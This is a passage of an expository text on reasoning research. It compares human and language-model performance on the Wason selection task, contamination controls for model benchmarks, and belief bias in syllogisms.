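In her own experiments, she gave the same strange rule two meanings. The rule, from a fictional culture, was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a prized food that men had to earn by getting a tattoo. The other story didn't mention earning anything and suggested, for instance, that tattooed men might live where cassava grows. With both stories, participants had to look for violations of the rule. Twenty-four Harvard students took part in each of four experiments, and each student also worked on an abstract problem and a travel problem of a kind that had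 sometimes improved performance in earlier studies.

The first experiment used a law as its rule, and the second used a private deal ("If you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root"). The third and fourth experiments repeated the first two with the halves of each rule switched, so the law became "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root".

| Problem and selection | Law | Deal | Law, switched | Deal, switched |
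|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange rule as exchange: p and not-q | 75% | 71% | 4% | 0% |
| Strange rule as exchange: not-p and q | 0% | 0% | 67% | 75% |
| Strange rule as description: p and not-q | 21% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Abstract rule: p and not-q | 25% | 29% | 12% | 33% |
| Familiar travel rule: p and not-q | 46% | 38% | 50% | 58% |

Memory can't easily explain the results in the first two columns. None of the students had experience of the cassava law. Eighteen of the 24 chose the correct cards when it described an exchange, but only five did when it described a pattern. They also did better with the strange exchange than with the familiar travel rule.

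The switched rules show that the high scores need not come from better logical reasoning. In all four experiments, most students picked the man who was eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, the only two who might be cheating. These cards are the logically correct choice under the original rule, where they are p and not-q, but not under the switched rule, where they are q and not-p. Cosmides concluded that the human mind has evolved a specialised procedure for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. A possible, less dramatic explanation of the switched result is that students understood from the story that only tattooed men were allowed to eat cassava, whatever the order of the words. The cards they chose are logically correct for that rule.

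Cosmides also claimed that no realistic rule outside social exchange had produced a reliable content effect, whereas exchange rules had done so in 16 out of 16 experiments. Twelve of those 16 came from Griggs and Cox, so the evidence is less varied than it sounds. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) objected that the cholera rule had helped people solve the task even though it involves no exchange. They classed the rule as a precaution because an inoculation protects the passenger who has it.

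### Testing a rule and catching violators

All these comparisons have the further weakness that they change the task as well as the content. In the original task, the participant has to find out whether a descriptive rule is true. In the bar version, the rule is given, and the participant has to find out whether people are obeying it. An under-age drinker would make a descriptive rule about the age of beer drinkers false, but would only break a law about the drinking age. Someone who does better in the bar version might be better at reasoning about permissions, or might find it easier to look for offenders than to test a claim.

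Jackson and Griggs argued in 1990 that the abstract permission rule had helped because of how Cheng and Holyoak presented it. Their instructions told participants to check for violations, and their cards used explicit negatives such as "has not fulfilled precondition P". Removing either feature eliminated the advantage. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, pointed out that replacing the explicit negatives had also changed the logic of the problem. The replacement card said "has fulfilled precondition Q", and someone who has fulfilled Q may well have fulfilled P too. Unless the instructions rule that out, the card is no longer a not-q card, and participants were right not to select it.

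If the presentation were responsible for the improvement, it should help with any rule. Kroger and colleagues therefore presented an arbitrary rule with both the violation-checking instructions and the explicit negatives, and performance did not improve. Performance on the permission rule improved strongly under the same conditions, and slightly even without the explicit negatives. So the instruction to look for violators is not enough by itself to improve performance, which agrees with the low scores for Cosmides's descriptive stories. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*, thought the usual comparison was still unfair, because the abstract permission problem has many features that Wason's bare original lacks. They wrote rich and bare versions of each kind of rule and separately varied whether participants reasoned from the rule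 or about it.

A descriptive rule can also be easy. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes a problem about a prince who has abolished unemployment benefits and boasts that the free market solves every problem. He says that in his country, "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". Participants had to choose the cards that would show whether this was true of four people, and 70 per cent chose correctly. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25 per cent did. Both claims are descriptive and nobody in either story is cheating. But in the first the prince is denying that there are unemployed adults, a group with a common name, whereas hardly anyone thinks of a working pensioner as a counterexample to a boast.

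Sperber and Girotto also report an experiment that made a deontic selection task hard. Participants checked whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed a rule requiring cholera immunisation for travel to East Africa. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent chose p and not-q. When participants learned that the rule had been dropped and that some misinformed clients might have obeyed it anyway, only 15 per cent chose p and not-q and 71 per cent chose p and q, because they were now looking for people who had been immunised unnecessarily.

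Both results support the relevance theory described in the previous section, and Sperber and Girotto even say that the selection task is the wrong tool for studying reasoning about cheaters. They were answering Cosmides and two colleagues, who had argued in 2000 that a specialised procedure, where one exists, should take over from general comprehension. The percentages don't settle that dispute, but they rule out the simple explanations. People can do well without having met the rule before and without the rule being deontic, and they can do badly with a deontic rule. The high average for deontic rules in the meta-analysis by Ragni and colleagues therefore reflects several causes, and a model could do well on the drinking-age problem because of any of them or because it has read about the problem.

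### People who have already seen the test

Human participants sometimes know a test in advance too. The best-studied case is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The test has appeared in so many studies, newspapers and websites that many participants recognise it.

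In 2016, Stieger and Reips asked 2,272 people whether they had seen the Cognitive Reflection Test problems or similar ones before. Forty-four per cent had, and they scored higher than those who had not. Prior exposure may have raised their scores, but people who enjoy puzzles may also be more likely both to come across such problems and to solve them. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick avoided relying on people's memories by following 14,053 online participants who took the test up to 25 times. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2018), they report that each extra attempt added only 0.024 correct answers on average. This gain came from the minority who kept spending time on the problems.

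The test also still predicted other measures for people who had seen it before. Bialek and Pennycook (2018) examined how test scores related to 17 other measures, including numeracy and susceptibility to other reasoning errors, in six studies with about 2,500 people. Those who had seen the test scored higher on it, but exposure did not significantly weaken the relationship between their scores and any of the other measures. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this is because people who improve with repetition do so by reflecting, which is what the test is meant to measure.

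This is reassuring about people, but it doesn't apply to language models. Participants who take the test repeatedly usually see only the questions, and nobody tells them whether they were right. A model's training text probably includes the solutions, so the model could improve without doing anything like reflecting.

### Removing memory from a model's test

Researchers can't undo a model's exposure to a problem, so they change the problem. Each kind of change removes only some of what memory could contribute.

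Giving a problem new names, numbers or objects stops a model from matching the exact text, but the model can still use what Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, assembling an answer from similar problems in its training data. For example, a bat and ball that cost $1.10 can become a hat and scarf that cost $2.20, but the solution is still to subtract the difference in price from the total and halve the result.

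Nonsense words, such as the "kleegs" and "feps" used by Dasgupta and colleagues, are a stronger control because a model has no beliefs about them. But they also remove the meaning that helps a reader, so a drop in accuracy may only show that nonsense is hard to follow.

Another method is to have a program write the problems. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built programs for 44 kinds of task, including sudoku, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Other software then works out every valid solution to each problem, so the marking doesn't depend on human judgement. They say that each kind of task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If the training data contained fewer than 10¹² of them, the chance of a new problem being among them would be below one in a thousand.

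That figure is only as reliable as the count of possible problems. For a few tasks, including one on logical formulas, the paper elsewhere claims only that there are more than 10¹² problems, so the calculation can't guarantee anything for those tasks. Many of the problems also differ only superficially. The Tower of Hanoi program gives the pegs different letters, which multiplies the number of problems without changing how anyone would solve them. Srivastava and colleagues say that their method prevents models from memorising particular problems, and that they count a general strategy learned from similar problems as genuine learning. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a model can solve sudokus, but it can't show whether the model worked out a method for itself or learned it from a textbook.

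Counterfactual problems test whether a model is relying on a routine it learned in training. They change a rule that nearly always holds in the training data, such as the order of the alphabet or the use of base ten in arithmetic, so that the routine produces a wrong answer.

### The letter-string dispute

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the string "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to make the same change to "pqrs". The usual answer is "pqrt", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

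Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the ordinary alphabet, which is very common in its training data. They gave people and GPT models problems that used an alphabet with some letters moved, or one made of symbols such as % and &. If "b" and "u" swap places, for example, "b" comes after "t". Replacing the last letter of "qrst" with the next one should then give "qrsb", but a solver who uses the usual order will answer "qrsu". According to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in 2025, people solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. The models were also less robust than people on altered versions of most of the other analogy problems.

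Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. To use a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to count to find each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time counted badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run a short program to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection. They asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. But finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several positions while also working out an analogy, so the check doesn't fully answer the objection. GPT-4's success with a program doesn't fully support the original claim either, since people needed no such help. Both sets of results show at most that GPT-4 could find the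 right relation between the strings but could not reliably apply it in an alphabet it had not practised.

The dispute concerned models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which are several generations old. A reasoning model can write out the new alphabet with a number beside each letter before it answers, which removes the obstacle that Webb and colleagues identified. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had scored 87.5 per cent on a new set of 100 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task is a puzzle about coloured grids in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

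Mitchell and her colleagues have since tested whether such models find the same rules as people. They gave people, o3 and two other reasoning models simpler grid puzzles, each built around one concept such as inside and outside, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. When their grids were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples by accident. A model may not have used the rule it gave, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how it found the answer. Still, they show why it can be hard to predict how a model that scores well on new problems will do on the next variation.

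### Testing what a model remembers

A researcher can also try to find out whether the model already knows the test, instead of changing it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* for four psychological questionnaires that measure personality, values, moral attitudes and antisocial traits. For example, one personality questionnaire asks people how much they agree that they are "reserved" and counts agreement as a sign of low extraversion.

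Researchers tested 21 models in several ways. They gave a model the name of a questionnaire and the number of a question and asked for the wording. They hid the most important word of a question and asked the model to supply it. They asked which trait each question measured and how many points each answer would earn. Finally, they told the model to aim for a particular score.

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
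|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recalled wording (1 = same meaning) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the trait |
| Hidden words supplied | 39% | 79% | No clean baseline |
| Questions matched to traits (1 = perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing among five traits |
| Average distance from the requested score | 0.45 points | 0.10 points | 1.73 points for guessing on a five-point scale |

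Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination. The evidence is good for GPT-5, which supplied nearly four-fifths of the hidden words and produced versions of the questions that were much closer to the originals than a definition would be. The average model's versions were no closer than a definition, so it may have remembered little more than the questionnaire's topic.

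High scores on the last two tests are weaker evidence of memorization. Someone who has never seen the questionnaire but knows what "extraversion" means can tell that a question about being reserved measures it, and can answer to appear outgoing. The study needed a set of newly written questions about the same traits. If models did equally well on those, the tests would be measuring their understanding of personality. If they did better on the published questions, the difference would be a better measure of contamination.

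A model that can produce any questionnaire score on request may produce the one that makes it look best, so it is hard to know what the questionnaire measures. Reasoning tests have a similar weakness, because a model that has never seen a particular problem may still recognise it as a well-known type of trick question, which gives it good reason to distrust the obvious answer.

Recall tests are better at showing that a model has seen a problem than at ruling it out. If a model completes a hidden sentence from an obscure problem word for word, it has almost certainly seen that problem. A model that fails the test may still have learned the answer, just as people often remember the solution to a riddle but not its wording.

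### A crossed set of items

Changing one feature at a time does not show whether several influences are acting together. An experimenter can separate them by combining every version of each feature with every version of the others. The next table shows these combinations for logical form, believability and familiar wording. Item 2 is a standard example in research on reasoning, and the others are variations on it. The last two columns show how two kinds of poor reasoner would answer. One says "valid" whenever the conclusion is believable, and the other remembers that the argument about flowers is invalid and otherwise guesses.

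| Item | Premises | Conclusion | Correct answer | From belief | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything with petals is a flower. Roses have petals. | Roses are flowers. | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| 2 | All flowers have petals. Roses have petals. | Roses are flowers. | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| 3 | Everything with petals is a flower. Umbrellas have petals. | Umbrellas are flowers. | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
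| 4 | All flowers have petals. Umbrellas have petals. | Umbrellas are flowers. | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 | Everything with a hull is a boat. Trawlers have hulls. | Trawlers are boats. | Valid | Valid | Guess |
| 6 | All boats have hulls. Trawlers have hulls. | Trawlers are boats. | Invalid | Valid | Guess |
| 7 | Everything with a hull is a boat. Teapots have hulls. | Teapots are boats. | Valid | Invalid | Guess |
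| 8 | All boats have hulls. Teapots have hulls. | Teapots are boats. | Invalid | Invalid | Guess |

Both poor reasoners can expect to get four of the eight items right, and so can someone who says "valid" every time. Comparing their results between items distinguishes them, even though their total scores don't.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do the answers depend on logical form? | How often the answer is "valid" for items 1, 3, 5 and 7, against items 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
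| Do they depend on belief? | How often the answer is "valid" for items 1, 2, 5 and 6, against items 3, 4, 7 and 8 |
| Is there a general leaning towards one answer? | How often the answer is "valid" over all eight items, when half are valid |
| Does memory of the published item matter? | Accuracy on item 2 minus item 1, against accuracy on item 6 minus item 5 |

The last comparison needs all four items because items 1 and 2 alone cannot separate memory from a habit of answering "invalid". Someone who remembers the published answer will get item 2 right and item 1 wrong, but so will someone who always answers "invalid". The person who always answers "invalid" will also get item 6 right and item 5 wrong, whereas remembering an argument about flowers does not help with one about boats. If all the flower items had been published with their answers, memory would help with each of them, and comparing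 items 1 to 4 with items 5 to 8 would be enough to detect it.

Familiarity here means that an item's wording has been published. In the human experiments, it usually meant experience with the subject. An item can be familiar in only one of these senses, as with the boat items, which have new wording but a familiar subject. To study both kinds of familiarity, a researcher would also need items about an obscure subject.

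A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so in items 3 and 7 the reader must accept that umbrellas have petals or teapots have hulls. Items 4 and 8 contain the same false premises, which keeps the comparison between valid and invalid arguments fair, but any effect of an unbelievable conclusion could come partly from the premise. Rewording the items can't fix this. One set of eight is also far too small, because a difference between flowers and boats might be due to some peculiarity of boats. A real test would need dozens of such sets on different subjects.

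If a model does well on the flowers and badly on the boats across many such sets, it may have memorised the published items, or the new ones may be harder. "Hull" is a rarer word than "petal", and a rare word can make a problem difficult even when its logic is easy. Every change discussed in this section carries the same risk. Jackson and Griggs changed the meaning of a card when they removed its explicit negative, and a scrambled alphabet adds counting to a test of analogy.

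The changed item therefore needs its own control. Testing people who have seen neither version can show whether the two are equally hard for people, although different things may be hard for a model. It also helps to test the extra step by itself, as Lewis and Mitchell did with neighbouring letters, and to make that test as demanding as the step in the full problem. The answer must also fit within the model's output limit. A Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes at least 255 moves, which Srivastava and colleagues estimate at about 3,060 tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces). They leave out any problem whose shortest solution would exceed a model's limit. Otherwise, a model that ran out of space would look like one that could not reason.

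## What the selection task shows about language models

In three studies published between 2022 and 2026, language models did better on the selection task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, as people do. The strongest models in the latest study solved nearly every problem about what someone must do but missed many problems about numbers and symbols. The cause of this difference is uncertain, partly because some of the answers marked wrong may be right.

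### Realistic and arbitrary rules

The main comparison with people is *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study that began in 2022. It used about a dozen rules of each of three kinds. One realistic rule required skydivers to have a parachute, an arbitrary one required cards with a plural word to have a positive emotion, and a nonsense one linked "less gluff" to "more caft". People and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so random choices would be right one time in six.

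The researchers recruited 985 people in the UK online, in two rounds. They offered the second group 50p for a correct answer, which improved performance little if at all. The percentages below follow from the regression results in the appendix and apply to a rule of typical difficulty.

| Participants | Answers | Correct, arbitrary rule | Correct, realistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 574 | 9% | 19% |
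| Faster participants | 445 | 8% | 12% |
| Slower participants (over 80 seconds) | 129 | 16% | 38% |
| Random choice of two cards | | 17% | 17% |

People did worse than chance with arbitrary rules because so many chose the two cards that the rule names. Even with realistic rules, they were right only 19 per cent of the time, far below the 64 per cent average for deontic rules in the meta-analysis by Ragni and colleagues. Many participants probably gave the problem little thought, since those who took longer were right much more often. A model that does better than the average participant in this study may therefore not do better than a careful person.

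The five models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. Another regression in the appendix implies that they averaged about 24 per cent with arbitrary rules and 60 per cent with realistic ones. The difference was statistically significant for three of the models and marginal for the other two, whose results varied widely from rule to rule. Most models did well with one arbitrary rule, about French words and positive numbers, and badly with the skydiving rule. Lampinen and colleagues could not explain why the French rule was easier. With so few rules of each kind, unusual results like these can noticeably change an average.

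The models did not write their answers. The researchers listed every possible pair of cards as a sentence and calculated how probable the model made each sentence after reading the problem. Some sentences are probable whatever the problem is, so they corrected for that:

score = log P(answer | problem) − log P(answer | instructions alone)

The sentence with the highest corrected score counted as the model's choice. The correction changed the results a lot. Without it, the larger PaLM 2 model scored above 75 per cent with every kind of rule, while Chinchilla did worse. Every model that beat chance still did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, so the direction of the content effect is better established than its size.

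Arbitrary rules might be harder only because it is harder to tell which cards fit them. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues asked Chinchilla simpler questions, such as whether "surgeon" or "janitor" better matches "work as a doctor", and found no substantial difference between the kinds of rule. They also mixed up the halves of realistic rules to make new ones, such as "If they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models still did well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than with sensible rules. The models would not have seen these mixed-up rules in training, so they can't have been relying only on memories of particular rules. When a rule contradicted common sense, for instance by requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, accuracy fell to about chance.

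Models and people also made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, or both cards for the same half of the rule. Models made these choices less often, and more often chose the not-p card together with one of the consequent cards. But changing the scoring method also changed the models' mistakes, and sometimes made those mistakes more like people's, so the difference is weak evidence that models and people approach the task differently.

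### Social rules and layout

In *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, Seals and Shalin (2023) tested whether models do better with social rules than with other realistic rules, and whether a clearer layout helps. They used 350 problems in matched sets, most of them new. For example, the rule that a laptop must have a plastic keyboard was paired with the unfamiliar rule that it must have a grass keyboard. The four main models were small even for 2023, with about 7 billion parameters each.

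With the same kind of corrected scoring, the models solved about 30 per cent of the realistic social problems. Seals and Shalin compare this with the 70 per cent or more of people who solve the drinking-age problem. With uncorrected probabilities, the four models scored between 6 and 16 per cent in the standard layout, which is below chance. Describing the fronts of the cards, the kind of thing on their backs, or both did not raise scores, and realistic rules were easiest in the standard layout. The models often chose neither of the cards about the first half of the rule, whereas people nearly always choose at least one. This looks more like a failure to understand the task than the usual human error.

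A flaw in the social rules makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. One familiar rule says "if the customer is over 25 they can drive a rental car". This gives permission but requires nothing, so a 27-year-old on a bus does not break it. Yet under the usual answer key for "if p then q", the correct cards are the 27-year-old and the bus. Anyone looking for rule-breakers would check the 15-year-old and the person driving the rental car, much as the students in Cosmides's experiments did with her switched rules. The beer rule, which people solve so well, puts the benefit first and the requirement second. Some of the 40-point difference between people and models may therefore come from the wording of the rules.

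### Deontic and descriptive rules in newer models

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) left out permissions for this reason. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to help write 20 deontic rules and 20 descriptive ones, then corrected them by hand. As in the human experiments on matching bias, they made four versions of each rule, with "not" in neither half, the first, the second or both, for a total of 160 problems.

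They tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Four were reasoning models: two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompt asked which cards to turn over to check whether the rule "holds true", and the model could choose any number of cards. An answer was correct only if it included both right cards and no others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last two columns are for a second prompt that let the non-reasoning models write out their steps before answering.

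| Model | Deontic | Descriptive | Deontic, with steps | Descriptive, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 | | |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 | | |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 83.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.8 | 43.8 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
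| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 41.2 |

Every model did better with deontic rules under every prompt, including a third prompt that contained two worked examples. The paper's text gives the largest difference as 41.2 percentage points, but its table shows a difference of 45 points for Qwen3 14B without examples. The study had no human participants, so its claim that models resemble people rests on earlier experiments with other problems.

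The consistency across models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine answered the same problems. If the 20 descriptive rules happened to be harder for some reason other than being descriptive, all nine models would have done worse on them.

### Other differences between the two kinds of rule

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of rule, but the examples in their appendix differ in several other ways. A typical deontic rule is that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. A typical descriptive rule is that if a number is a multiple of 3, the opposite side shows a musical instrument. Only the deontic rule contains a word of obligation, and it is about a person doing something in an everyday setting rather than marks on cards.

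The cards also differ. In the guard problem, one card reads "Guard unlocking the door", which nearly repeats the rule. In the other problem, the model has to recognise that a violin is a musical instrument and that 9 is a multiple of 3. These steps are easy, but the model could get either one wrong, and the paper includes no separate test of them like the one Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla.

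Words such as "must" probably don't fully explain why the models did better with realistic rules, because Lampinen and colleagues used "must" in their arbitrary rules too. Familiarity with the particular rule is also an unlikely explanation, because few people have heard of a guard who has to unlock a door when it is sunny. The remaining possible explanations are the everyday setting, the idea of obligation and the wording of the cards. An experimenter could separate the first two by adding everyday descriptive rules ("if it is sunny, the guard unlocks the door") and deontic rules about symbols ("a card with a multiple of 3 must have a musical instrument on the back").

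### Extra cards that may be correct

gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 24 of the 80 descriptive problems. Those answers left out a needed card only four times but included 21 cards that the answer key counts as unnecessary.

Some of these cards may need to be turned after all. In the example prompt that Abe and colleagues print, the rule is that a spiral always has a primary colour on the opposite side, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The expected answer is the spiral and the green card. But the prompt doesn't specify that each card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. The triangle could have a spiral on its back, which would make the rule false because the side opposite the spiral would not be a primary colour. A strict reasoner should therefore turn the triangle too. If the rule were that the opposite side is *not* a primary colour, a spiral behind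 the triangle would not break the rule, and the triangle would not need to be turned.

The model's choices fit this reading. gpt-oss-120b turned the not-p card (the triangle in this example) in 8 of 20 cases with the plain descriptive rules, and in none when the second half of the rule contained "not". For Qwen3 32B, the counts were 5 and 0.

The same thing happens in one of the paper's examples of an error. The rule says that if a card does not show a musical note, the other side does not have a word for a feeling. Both gpt-oss models turned a card reading "Fast". The rule applies to that card because "Fast" is not a musical note, and "Sad" on the back would break it. Abe and colleagues nevertheless find the models' answers hard to interpret.

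This reading does not explain everything, because it also requires extra cards for rules with "not" only in the first half, where gpt-oss-120b seldom added any. Still, it could account for a good part of the model's 30-point difference between deontic and descriptive rules. Deontic problems hardly raise the issue, because nobody expects a card that reads "Rainy" to have "Sunny" on the back. Wason told participants what kind of thing was on each side of the cards. Adding a similar sentence to the prompt would show how much of the difference remains.

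### Matching bias and models that seldom err

Abe and colleagues also conclude that the models' errors look more like matching bias than confirmation bias. The evidence is very good for some models, such as Gemma 3 27B. With plain descriptive rules, it turned the q card in 18 of 20 cases and never turned the not-q card, which the task required. When the rule ended in "not q", it turned the q card in 19 of 20 cases, and that card was now correct. A model with confirmation bias would have switched to the not-q card. At least 29 of Gemma's 31 correct answers with descriptive rules came from rules with "not" in the second half, so most of its score may be due to matching.

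The smaller gpt-oss model shows a weaker version of the same pattern with deontic rules, where it made 26 errors. Gemma 3 12B turned the not-p card for 15 of the 20 plain deontic rules, a choice that neither bias predicts. In the guard problem, this meant checking what the guard does when it rains.

The other three reasoning models made only three errors in 240 answers to deontic problems. In two of these, Qwen3 14B turned the card named in the first half of the rule and ignored the "not", as matching predicts. In the third, Qwen3 32B left out a card. Three errors are too few to show a bias. These models made many more errors with descriptive rules, but most of the extra cards they chose were not named in the rule, which is the opposite of matching. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this exception. Their conclusion about matching bias is reasonable for most of the weaker models, but the results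 don't support it for the strongest.

### The ten-token limit

In the main test, the models not trained to reason had to answer within ten tokens. That was enough for an answer such as "1,4" but not for working through the problem first. The reasoning models had at least 6,000 tokens for the same problems. The top and bottom halves of the table therefore differ in how developers trained the models and in how much the models could write.

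In the last two columns of the table, the ordinary models also had 6,000 tokens, which removes most of this second difference. OLMo and the smallest Gemma improved with both kinds of rule. Llama improved by 21 points with deontic rules but got worse with descriptive ones, so its content effect grew from 10 points to almost 39. The two larger Gemma models did worse with both. The short limit held some of these models back, but even with 6,000 tokens, none of them came close to the three best reasoning models on deontic rules.

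### Ceiling effects

When nearly every answer is correct, a test can no longer distinguish between subjects or conditions, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. The best models in the study by Abe and colleagues reached this ceiling on the deontic problems. Their scores of 100, 98.8 and 97.5 per cent differ by at most two problems, which could easily be chance.

A model with a perfect score can still have a nonzero error rate. With a true error rate of 3.7 per cent, a model would get all 80 problems right about one time in 20 if the problems were independent. The 80 deontic problems are not fully independent, because they are four versions each of 20 rules. If a model always got all four versions of a rule right or all four wrong, it could have an error rate of about 14 per cent and still get a perfect score equally often.

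Ceiling effects distort comparisons between conditions too. With two worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 32B rose from 60 to 75 per cent on descriptive rules and from 98.8 to 100 per cent on deontic ones. The content effect shrank by 14 points, but the deontic score could rise by only one problem, so the smaller effect doesn't show that content mattered less. Very low scores also distort comparisons. The small models that Seals and Shalin tested scored so close to chance that a content effect had little room to appear.

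The difference between matched versions of a problem can still be measured when scores are near the ceiling, provided that one version is hard enough. For example, gpt-oss-120b solved 19 of the 20 descriptive rules with "not" in the second half but only 11 or 12 of the plain ones. Its overall score of 70 per cent does not show this difference, which led to the question about the backs of the cards.

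A model's score on a single run doesn't show how consistent it is. Suppose two models each average 98 per cent on a test of 100 problems. The first always fails the same two problems, and the second has a 2 per cent chance of failing any problem. If each takes the test ten times, the first will get 98 problems right in all ten runs, but the second will get only about 82 right in all ten. The percentages that Abe and colleagues report fit with each model answering each problem once, although they ran the reasoning models at settings that allow answers to vary.

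The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal a content effect that doesn't show in the answers it gives. Lampinen and colleagues also gave their models easy problems such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…", where the model had to choose between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". Accuracy was nearly perfect whether or not the right answer matched the real world. But the models favoured their chosen answer less strongly when it contradicted the facts, by about 0.6 standard deviations. This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. The researchers could use it on GPT-3.5 only because OpenAI briefly made that model's probabilities available.

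### The missing results for leading models

None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. The research group Epoch AI lists the models that set new records on its index of general capability. Its list for August 2025 to June 2026 runs from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 and includes none of the models discussed here. No selection-task results have turned up for the listed models, although their developers may have unpublished ones. Since gpt-oss-120b already solves every deontic problem in the set, stronger models would probably do so too, and their overall scores would not be very informative.

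The closest recent work uses another of Wason's puzzles, the 2-4-6 task. Participants try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one fits. People tend to propose sets that fit their current guess, so they rarely discover that the guess is too narrow. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives this task to language models and makes them alternate between guessing the rule and testing a set. The experimenters can see whether each test could have counted against the latest guess, even when the model eventually finds the rule. The comparison with people is loose because Wason's participants chose when to guess and could stop once they were right, while the models continue for a fixed number of turns and get no immediate feedback on their guesses.

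## How belief in a conclusion distorts judgments of validity

In the selection task, people choose what evidence to look for. Psychologists also study reasoning by showing people a complete argument and asking whether its conclusion follows from its premises. People and many language models accept an argument more often when its conclusion is believable, an effect psychologists call belief bias. Since 2010, psychologists have argued about whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or only makes them more willing to say "valid". Studies of language models seldom distinguish between these two effects.

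### Four arguments about cigarettes

A syllogism is an argument whose two premises and conclusion link three categories using "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used four kinds of syllogism, which varied in whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. The table gives an adapted example of each kind and the percentage that participants accepted in each of three experiments.

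| Kind | Example | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
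| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The third argument is the tempting one. It is invalid because its premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, which would make the conclusion false.

Critics of earlier studies had suggested that people misread premises and then reasoned correctly from the misreading. For example, someone who takes "all dogs are animals" to mean that all animals are dogs will reach strange conclusions even if their logic is sound. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only "no" and "some" premises, which mean the same thing when their terms are swapped. In the third experiment, they also told participants twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Participants were right 97 per cent of the time when logic and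 belief agreed, but only 43 per cent when they conflicted.

Participants also distinguished valid from invalid arguments less well when they believed the conclusion. In the second experiment, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 20 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 points when it was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic mainly when they disagree. Another explanation they offered is that people may not realise that a conclusion has to be certain given the premises, not merely possible. A third is that the unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, rated about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale, while the believable ones were rated near the top.
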